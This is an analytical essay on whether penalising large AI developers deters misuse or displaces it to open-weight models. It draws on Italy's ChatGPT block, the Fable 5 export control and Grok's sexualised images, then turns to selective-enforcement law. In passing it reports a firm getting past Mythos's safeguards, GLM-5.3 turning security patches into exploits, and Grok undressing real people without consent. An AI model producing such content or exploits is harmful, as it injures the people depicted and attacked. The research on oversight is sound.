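A company is judgment-proof only in relation to a particular sum. A start-up that would be bankrupted by a $20 billion penalty might still be able to pay a €15 million fine, and a firm that couldn't survive a €15 million fine can usually pay €50,000. Small firms therefore respond to penalties for small wrongs. They are harder to deter when they stand to gain a lot from breaking a rule compared with everything they own.

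In the earlier example, a firm gained €50,000 by skipping a safety test. A penalty deters the firm only if p times the most it can lose exceeds €50,000.

| Most the firm can lose | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| €15 million | 0.33% |
| €1 million | 5% |
| €200,000 | 25% |

Suppose the lawsuits against OpenAI persuade every firm that its own chance of punishment is 1% instead of 0.1%. That increase would deter the firm with €15 million at stake but not the other two. A study that measured only whether small firms had noticed the lawsuits would show that they had, but not that the risk they perceived was still too low to change their behavior.

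Trout's criticism of the standard judgment-proof model suggests that regulators can deter some small firms. The model includes only the money a firm has now, and leaves out future profits and whatever else the owners would lose in a bankruptcy. If a start-up has €1 million in the bank and expects to earn another €5 million, an order that closes it costs €6 million, and a 0.83% chance of such an order is enough to deter it. The threat of closure can therefore deter a promising business when a fine would not. It is less effective against three people who built an app in a weekend and could launch another under a new name.

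Competition can weaken deterrence. Trout argues that many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind their rivals than about rare, uncertain claims for damages. A company with six months of cash left has little reason to fear a fine that would arrive in two years. Competition affects larger developers too, and being able to pay doesn't guarantee caution. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

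Insurers could extend the deterrent effect of a large case to small firms that haven't heard of it. Business customers commonly require AI suppliers to have general liability and cyber insurance, according to Trout. After a large claim against OpenAI, an insurer might ask a small supplier how it tests its chatbot and charge more if the answer is poor. This works only while insurers cover AI accidents, and Trout found that more of them were starting to exclude such losses. A firm without that coverage would have to pay any claim from its own few assets.

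### How far open-weight models lag

If penalties don't reach the parties who take over an activity, the harm depends on what their models can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. An Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

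The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models that scored 157 in March and 162 in April, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

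AISI's own tests earlier in the summer gave a gap of four to seven months for older open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag also depend on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them towards well-known tests. If so, users who leave ChatGPT for an open-weight model will lose more quality than one would expect from the headline figures, and fewer will leave than those figures would lead one to expect.

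Displacement does more harm when open-weight models are close behind the leading models, because more people switch to them and can do more with them. Suppose OpenAI releases a model with a new ability, and a regulator immediately makes it disable that ability for nine months while it builds safeguards. If open-weight models are two years behind, nobody can get the ability elsewhere before the order ends. If they are six months behind, people can use a version without safeguards for the last three months of the order. If they are three months behind, people can use one for the last six months.

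Lower prices also make moving easier. A long simulated network attack that AISI ran cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models. At advertised prices, a run of the same length cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

For harms such as scam messages, which weaker models already write well, it hardly matters whether the gap is three months or ten.

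### How harmful the displaced activity would be

In cybersecurity, there are good reasons to expect each misuse to do more harm after it moves to an open-weight model, because nobody may be monitoring the model and it may already be capable enough for the attack. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 cheaply turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

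The hardware needed to run such a model reduces the danger somewhat. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick, which is far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people who switched to it would probably use a commercial host, which can monitor its customers by choice or because a regulator requires it. A criminal group with money for its own servers would escape that monitoring.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that they have done much damage. He observed in October that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little public evidence of serious harm. Later that month, a wave of critical software flaws came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps to his view but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that an attacker who has found a flaw still needs to take several more steps to hurt anyone. To exploit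 one Firefox flaw, for example, the attacker also had to get people to visit a particular website.

Lambert's argument is about the total harm from open-weight models, but the effect of displacement depends on how much harm the same activity does on an open-weight model compared with the closed one. If OpenAI's monitoring stopped two out of every three attacks, attackers who moved to an equally capable unmonitored model would do three times as much harm, even if the total remained small. Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, but they would have had most of that benefit without enforcement against OpenAI.

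The answer also depends on which model people switch to. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer deliberately weakened its hacking ability, while GLM-5.3 is stronger at hacking and has safeguards that are easy to bypass. People who want to attack networks will presumably choose GLM-5.3, and people who want homework help may prefer Kimi.

### When enforcement still reduces harm

The earlier test for displacement asked whether the share of activity that moves, multiplied by its relative harm, is below one. That test left out any improvement among firms that take the penalty as a warning. Let D be the harm that enforcement prevents at the targeted firms, λ the share of that activity that moves elsewhere, and r the harm from each unit there relative to before. Let S be the harm avoided at other firms through general deterrence. Then

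net gain = D(1 − λr) + S.

With no general deterrence, S is zero, and the net gain is a fixed share of D:

| | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| λ = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | –50% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25% | –50% | –125% |

Suppose a penalty makes ChatGPT refuse certain medical questions, which prevents 100 injuries a year among its users (D). Half of the questions move to apps that run on open-weight models. If the apps are as safe as ChatGPT was, they cause 50 injuries and the penalty prevents 50 overall. If they are twice as dangerous, they cause 100 and the penalty prevents none overall. If they are three times as dangerous, they cause 150, and the penalty reduces injuries overall only if the number it prevents at other firms (S) is more than 50, or half of D.

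The five conditions suggest that rival large developers are the most likely to react and so contribute to S, followed by domestic open-weight companies about to release a model. Small deployers might improve their advertising and labels. Anonymous people who modify models would contribute almost nothing.

Deterring a careful rival can even backfire. Suppose half of the questions that leave ChatGPT go to Google's Gemini, which is just as safe, and half go to apps that are three times as dangerous. The 25 injuries at Google and 75 at the apps add up to 100, so the penalty breaks even. If the penalty also deters Google from answering the questions, and those users choose the apps instead, the apps cause 150 injuries. Some of Google's existing users will leave for the apps too, so S must be net of the resulting harm.

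The result improves if the penalty also influences the apps' owners. If all the displaced questions go to these apps, and the penalty persuades their owners to add safeguards that halve the danger, r falls from 3 to 1.5. Injuries from the apps then fall from 150 to 75, and the penalty prevents 25 overall. A regulator therefore gains most by deterring the firms that users would move to. If those firms are small deployers with a business to protect, a few cases against them may add more deterrence than another case against OpenAI. If users run a downloaded model themselves, there is no deployer to bring a case against.

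Nobody has measured λ, r or S for AI. The 0.5 for λ is an illustration, although rivals' extra discharges canceled about half of the benefit in the water-pollution study. A regulator could estimate λ by comparing traffic at apps and model hosts before and after a restriction. Measuring r would be much harder because it requires counting harm done by people nobody monitors.

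## What happened when large AI developers were restricted

Three restrictions on large AI developers allow a rough comparison. In each case, a government made an AI product unavailable or pressed its developer to limit it, and researchers or journalists recorded some of what people did next.

| Case | What users lost | For how long | What the data track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2023 | ChatGPT, for people in Italy | Four weeks | Programmers' output, and searches for ways round the block |
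| United States, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models, worldwide | 19 days | The models that programmers credited, and traffic at a routing service |
| Grok, from January 2026 | Edited images that undress real people | Lasting, but introduced in stages | Images posted on X, and later tests of apps |

The American order was an export control, not a penalty for a proven violation. It can show where users go when a model becomes unavailable, but it is weak evidence of whether punishing one developer deters others. The Italian and Grok cases involved alleged breaches of the law, so they provide evidence on both questions.

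### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the authority complained that OpenAI didn't tell people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and didn't check that users were at least 13. It also complained that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting the authority's conditions.

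*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the first week of Italy's block on ChatGPT. It compared the public activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain, using more than 36,000 accounts on the code-sharing platform GitHub. Italian programmers' overall output didn't measurably fall. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on a given day for two working days, after which the effect shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing them down. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems.

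An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported the much more alarming result that Italian programmers' output had halved for two working days. That version used about 8,000 accounts and measured output only by releases of finished software. The result held only for people who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 paper replaces that version and covers more people and broader measures of output.

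Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index, compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. The rise faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), a second study of the ban, also found that VPN searches rose and then returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

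Someone who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN is still using it. In the previous section's formula, this evasion reduces D, the harm that enforcement prevents at the targeted firm, even before any users move to other developers. But searches don't show how many people succeeded, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

The study can't measure how many people moved to rivals, because a programmer who switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, would look much the same in the data as one who worked without AI. Copilot stayed available, as did Claude and Google's Bard, which had launched a few weeks earlier. But there were far fewer alternatives than there are now, and hardly anyone had a capable open-weight model to download, so a similar block today would probably send more people elsewhere.

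OpenAI changed its practices to get back into the Italian market, but the case's effect on other developers is less clear. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The OpenAI case had evidently not persuaded every newcomer to settle data protection questions before launch, though it may have persuaded some.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

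Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train it.

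The government didn't publish its letter, and accounts of its reasons conflict. Tech Policy Press reports that officials acted after another company said it had got past the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same things. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

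#### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of the Fable 5 users whose choices are visible moved to another Anthropic model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua counted the models they credited in proposed code changes, where Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model used.

| | Fable 5 available (9–12 June) | Suspended | After it returned (2–15 July) |
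|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals crediting Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

During the suspension, only about 7% of the group's proposals credited Claude. Of those, 74.6% credited Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still on sale. The table leaves out proposals that don't credit Claude, so a programmer who had switched entirely to a rival, such as a Chinese model, would not appear in it.

In Hua's wider count of everything the group proposed, the share with a Claude credit was 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days and fell to 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before the model's release. This is some evidence that people did not abandon Anthropic in large numbers, because the share should then have dropped below its earlier level. But habits of crediting a model can change too, and people probably credited a new model more often while it was new.

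Losing Fable 5 did these programmers little visible harm. They proposed about 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards. The share of proposals accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the programmers approved their own work, so acceptance shows whether they thought the work was finished, not whether it was good. Still, the results suggest they had little reason to leave, because Opus 4.8 was available in the same tool and met their needs.

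Some users did not go back to Fable 5 when it became available again. The 26.9% in the table understates its share, because a third of the group's credited proposals in July named no model, mostly due to one person's custom settings. Among proposals that did name a model, about 41% credited Fable 5, still half the original share. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study of the episode, Anthropic had also started sending some coding tasks to Opus 4.8 automatically and capping weekly use. People may have stayed away because of those limits, or because they had found that they didn't need the newer model.

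#### Did Chinese models gain?

Commentators quickly predicted that Chinese developers would benefit. Four days after the order, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it might greatly increase the use of open models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Stimson Center predicted that some countries would turn to Chinese AI. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for alternatives.

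The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's data to calculate each vendor's share of the text that users sent in June. The two totals for Chinese vendors below are the sums of the paper's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
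|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| The other four Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But GLM's developer, Z.ai, gained 6.7 points while the other four Chinese vendors lost 8.5, so the Chinese total fell slightly. These figures fit at least as well with the explanation that many of GLM's new users came from DeepSeek or MiniMax and had never used Fable 5.

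The timing also suggests that the order alone did not cause the rise in GLM traffic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. In the three days between the order and the release, traffic to GLM models was below its usual level of about 63 billion tokens a day, even on the Monday. It jumped to 262 billion on the day of the release and 600 billion the day after. (These daily figures also mean that the zeros in the table should be between 1% and 2%.) If losing Fable 5 had been enough to make people switch to GLM, some of them should have switched before GLM-5.2 came out. Both events may have contributed, since a programmer who had just lost Fable 5 had an extra reason to try GLM-5.2, but the data can't show how much each one mattered.

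A new model can shift market share without any restriction on developers. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of global use rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release. Chinese open-weight developers already had more than half of OpenRouter's traffic in April 2026, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Digital Today links their lead over American firms partly to changes in those firms' subscription pricing.

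OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual sample. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they should switch more readily than a bank with an Anthropic contract. Counting tokens also gives more weight to cheap models used for bulk work than to expensive ones. Anthropic's share in the last week of June was only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before it released Fable 5, and its traffic was about a fifth higher because OpenRouter as a whole had grown.

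Later evidence is even harder to interpret. Forkast reports that DeepSeek became the top trending vendor on a business software index from Ramp, a corporate spending company, and describes this as companies working around American restrictions. A trending rank shows fast growth, but not how many customers a vendor has or which supplier they left. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so growth in Chinese models since then could be due to that model as much as to any lasting distrust of American suppliers.

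Officials were worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, but these figures cover programmers writing ordinary software and businesses buying it, not the people the order was meant to stop. An attacker who lost access to Mythos couldn't replace it as easily as a programmer could replace Fable 5, because open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in programming. The order may therefore have shifted little of the activity that worried officials to other models, but nobody has measured this.

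#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder restriction at about the same time. The government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like the government "picking winners and losers". According to Forkast, about 20 organisations had access to the leading version.

This case provides even less evidence of displacement. Nobody lost a model they were already using, so the restriction could only have displaced customers who would have bought GPT-5.6 and chose something else. OpenAI's share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 2.9% to 4.5% in the second half of June, but that traffic went to its older models, and some of it may have come from people who had lost Fable 5.

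### Sexualised images made with Grok

The Grok case is closer to ordinary enforcement, because regulators suspected a company of breaking the law and it changed its product. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before this and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

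Regulators acted unusually quickly over images generated by Grok. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the sequence. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. X then limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. That day X announced further restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

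AI Forensics, a European research group, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the Grok images it sampled on X in late December, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. Grok also posted fewer images overall. Paying users had made only 22% of them before the restriction, so if those users continued at the same rate, Grok posted 22 images for every 100 it had posted before. About two of those 22 would show people in minimal clothing, down from 53 of the original 100, a fall of about 96%. The true fall was smaller if people bought subscriptions to keep making images.

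#### From X to Grok's own app

A company under pressure about one product could leave the same ability in another. The January restrictions covered Grok's account on X but not its app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics found the material there far more explicit than anything on X. It also noted that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, covered X but not Grok's app and website.

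Moving the images out of public view would still have prevented some harm, because strangers could see the photos of women that Grok altered on X. It would also have made the remaining harm harder to measure. In early February, Reuters tests found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

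By April, Grok's phone apps had also changed. *Dangerous by Design*, a report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes tests in which the apps refused to undress women in uploaded photos. The photos were AI-generated and showed women who don't exist. However, a small app that ran on Grok did undress them. Its developer, in Tokyo, said he hadn't known that Grok could produce such extreme images, and he tightened the app's settings after the researchers contacted him.

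That app clearly illustrates a gap between a large developer and a small deployer. Supporters of concentrated enforcement argue that pressure on a large developer also changes every product built on its model. xAI was able to refuse these requests in its own app, yet it was still fulfilling them for a paying customer. To get the wider effect, a regulator has to ask for safeguards in the service xAI sells to other businesses and test them there.

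#### Did users move to other apps and sites?

The available counts of visits to nudify sites are too far apart in time to show what people did after X restricted Grok in January. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. A year later, Mantzarlis counted 6.3 million visits to such sites from the EU alone. An overall decline in traffic is therefore unlikely, and traffic may well have grown, but the two counts may cover different sites.

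Download figures are no better as evidence. Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps* reported that in January the Tech Transparency Project found 102 nudify apps with 705 million combined downloads. In April the project found a different set with 483 million. Both are lifetime totals, so the lower April figure doesn't mean that fewer people were downloading such apps.

A large shift of activity to other sites would have been visible in their monthly traffic. Three million sexualised images in nine days is about 10 million a month. If half of that activity had moved to the ten leading sites, at one visit per image, their traffic would have risen by about 50%. Monthly counts from December 2025 to March 2026 would be enough to test whether such a shift occurred.

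Most of the nudification on Grok probably didn't move to other tools after the restriction. Nudify tools existed long before January, but Grok let everyone on X use one for free by replying to a photo. Many people who joined in because it was easy and others were doing it would probably not search for a specialised site and pay to use it.

Committed users behave differently from casual ones. In spring 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed, and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a section of the message board 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. The number of posts there rose well above an estimate of what it would have been without these events, and 86% of the posts sampled were requests for sexual images of people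 who hadn't consented. The estimate is less certain than usual because an incident in mid-April had disrupted posting. MrDeepfakes users had also sought the forum out, so the study is a better guide to what Grok's most determined users did than to what the others did.

#### What made xAI change

Each time X tightened its restrictions, it did so within days of an official step, which is consistent with regulators' pressure having worked. But victims, journalists and campaigners were also criticizing the company during those two weeks, so it might have acted anyway. No regulator had fined xAI over the images by then. Blocks in two countries and the threat of more may have mattered more than any eventual fine.

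A recent fine for other offences evidently hadn't made X cautious. The European Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2025, partly for refusing researchers access to public data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. The flood of sexualized images began within weeks of that fine.

The case also gives little sign of general deterrence among small apps. In April, three months after the investigations made headlines around the world, 18 of the 46 apps that came up in the watchdog's searches of Apple's store could undress a woman in a photo, as could 20 of 49 in Google's. No earlier rate is available for comparison, so some apps may have stopped. DreamFace and RemakeFace, which had produced nude images in January, now produced only bikini images. But the watchdog had reported its January findings to Apple and Google, and each had removed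 more than two dozen apps, so the threat of removal is a likelier cause than an investigation of xAI.

### Whether other developers have changed their practices

Other large developers made changes after the June order, but not in response to an example. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Anthropic's experience may have made refusal look riskier, which would be a spillover, but policy was already moving in this direction. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, called for a voluntary framework that would give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model.

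The states' lawsuits against OpenAI and the Commission's October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test of deterrence because they concern suspected wrongdoing. Several developers took visible precautions in the second half of 2026, but most did so too early to be responding to the lawsuits or the questions. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the first of the eight-state suits, and Meta disclosed its own model's break-in the same month. Publicity about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July could have influenced both decisions.

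Moonshot's decision to weaken the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to date. The model went on sale nine days after the eight states sued, so Moonshot had probably begun the work before the suits. Moonshot also had its own reasons to avoid being the developer whose model enabled a major attack.

So far, no change at another developer can be traced to the actions against OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the suits are less than two months old and companies rarely explain a precaution by citing a rival's legal troubles. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 from before and after 14 October, and checking whether Google or Meta tightened the practices named in the complaints more than other practices. Smaller firms don't have to publish these frameworks, so researchers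 would have to test their products instead.

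## Legal and political limits on singling firms out

Even if the suits against OpenAI make other developers more careful, OpenAI can object that the states singled it out from many companies with similar faults. Supporters and critics of concentrated enforcement disagree about whether such a choice is lawful and fair, and about whether an unfair choice weakens the warning to other developers.

### Acting against one violator before its competitors

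American courts have mostly let agencies choose which firms to pursue. In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the Supreme Court reviewed FTC orders telling two companies to stop illegal price discrimination (charging competing customers different prices in a way that harms competition). One of them, C. E. Niehoff & Co., said it would go out of business if it had to charge everyone the same price while its competitors did not, and a lower court let it delay compliance.

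The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the FTC decides whether to act against one firm before its competitors and that judges should step in only for a "patent abuse of discretion". It reasoned that the FTC is best placed to judge which firms compete with each other, whether a suspected practice is widespread, and how to spend a limited budget.

The Court came closer to setting a limit in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). Universal-Rundle made plumbing fixtures and gave discounts of about 10% on truckload orders, which some of its customers could not afford to place. After the FTC ordered it to stop discriminating between competing customers, the company asked the agency to delay the order while it investigated the whole industry. The company offered evidence that its main competitors gave discounts of about 18%. It also said it had 5.75% of the market, compared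 with 32% for the largest firm, and had lost money three years in a row. A lower court sided with the company, fearing that the "giants in the field" would benefit.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the evidence didn't show that the competitors' discounts harmed competition. The FTC would not necessarily have had to wait even if every competitor had been proven to be breaking the law. But the Court added that the FTC has no "unbridled power" to bring proceedings that "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

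A large AI developer would struggle to use that exception, because it would have to show both that the order threatened its survival and that the agency had no sensible reason to act against it first. A break-in by the developer's own models is a sensible reason. A start-up could more easily show that an order would destroy it, so the exception probably protects small firms better than large ones.

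### Leaving other violators alone

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes it very difficult for people harmed by a small developer to force a regulator to pursue it. Prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the FDA had never approved, and it declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its chances of winning against other uses of its staff, and that when it declines to act it doesn't use its power against anyone's liberty or property.

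Congress can override this presumption by writing enforcement priorities into a statute. The Court also left open what judges should do if an agency abandoned its duties altogether or violated someone's constitutional rights by refusing to act. Outside these situations, a parent whose child was harmed by an obscure companion app can't make a federal agency sue the app's owner, though they may be able to sue directly.

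### Proving an unconstitutional choice

A defendant can also argue that a prosecutor chose them for a reason the Constitution forbids, such as race. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine pointed to 24 drug cases that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, all of which had Black defendants. The Supreme Court refused to give them access to the prosecutors' files because they hadn't identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

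To win a selective-prosecution claim, a defendant must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. This is hard partly because the best evidence about people prosecutors chose not to charge is often in the prosecutors' own files. The Supreme Court has said the task isn't impossible. In 1886 it ruled for a Chinese laundry owner after San Francisco refused permits to 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to 80 non-Chinese applicants in similar conditions.

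OpenAI would also have difficulty challenging selective enforcement because size and fame are not protected characteristics. It could argue that a state had no rational reason to treat it worse than a similar company, but the state's limited staff and a serious incident are both rational reasons. OpenAI would also have to identify a similar company. It could point to Google, whose chatbot also reaches teenagers, but the state could answer that Google made different promises about safety.

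Another ruling is directly relevant to companies that report their own incidents. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a policy of prosecuting men who refused to register for the military draft only if they had reported themselves or been reported by others. Wayte, a vocal protester, said this singled out dissenters. The Court ruled against him because many other men who had reported themselves were never prosecuted and he hadn't shown that the government targeted him for protesting.

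OpenAI and Anthropic likewise reported their own models' break-ins. The reasoning in *Wayte* probably permits regulators to pursue the two companies anyway, even though doing so discourages candour.

### Retaliation for speech

A firm that can't prove selective prosecution may still have a claim if the government punished it for protected speech. It doesn't have to find a similar company that the government left alone, but it generally has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment and that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government can then defeat the claim by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech.

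Anthropic won such a claim in August 2026. The US Department of War had asked it to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides argued their case in public. In February and March, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

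In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal court in California ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation. It found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The officials' entire written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three measures. Days before the measures, they had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and they kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. The judge thought both the threat and the negotiations were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

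Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation under a different statute, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It lost that case in September. The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

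In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

OpenAI could not defeat the state lawsuits merely by showing that it had criticised the attorneys general. The states accuse it of breaking consumer law, whereas the government hadn't charged Anthropic with an offence. People who sue over a retaliatory criminal prosecution generally have to show that prosecutors lacked probable cause, or reasonable grounds, for the charge. Civil cases may not follow the same rule, but a developer that has actually broken the law will find it harder to argue that it was targeted for its speech.

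### Equal treatment in the EU

EU institutions must treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective reason not to. This rule does little in practice to protect a company that has broken the law. In the *Wood Pulp* cartel case of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a penalty by arguing that the Commission hadn't fined another trader.

The Commission may also set priorities. In *Automec*, a 1992 competition case, an EU court accepted that the Commission can prioritize some complaints over others and need not investigate them all. It must still examine each complaint carefully and explain why it rejects one, which is more than *Heckler* generally requires of an American agency. The AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, so a small company could ask the Commission to act against a developer that the Commission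 had overlooked. No EU court has yet decided how far the competition rulings apply to such complaints.

Equal treatment affects the size of a fine more than the choice of whom to fine. If the Commission penalised OpenAI and Anthropic for the same violation, it would have to calculate both fines the same way or justify the difference. The Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine under the Act.

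### Political motives

Courts leave enforcers so much freedom that politics can influence who faces a case without anyone breaking the law. In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, Gulen and Myers (2018) looked for such influence in Clean Water Act enforcement. They compared facilities near borders between presidential battleground states and neighbouring states that were not battlegrounds. The data cover 11,398 facilities between 1976 and 2014.

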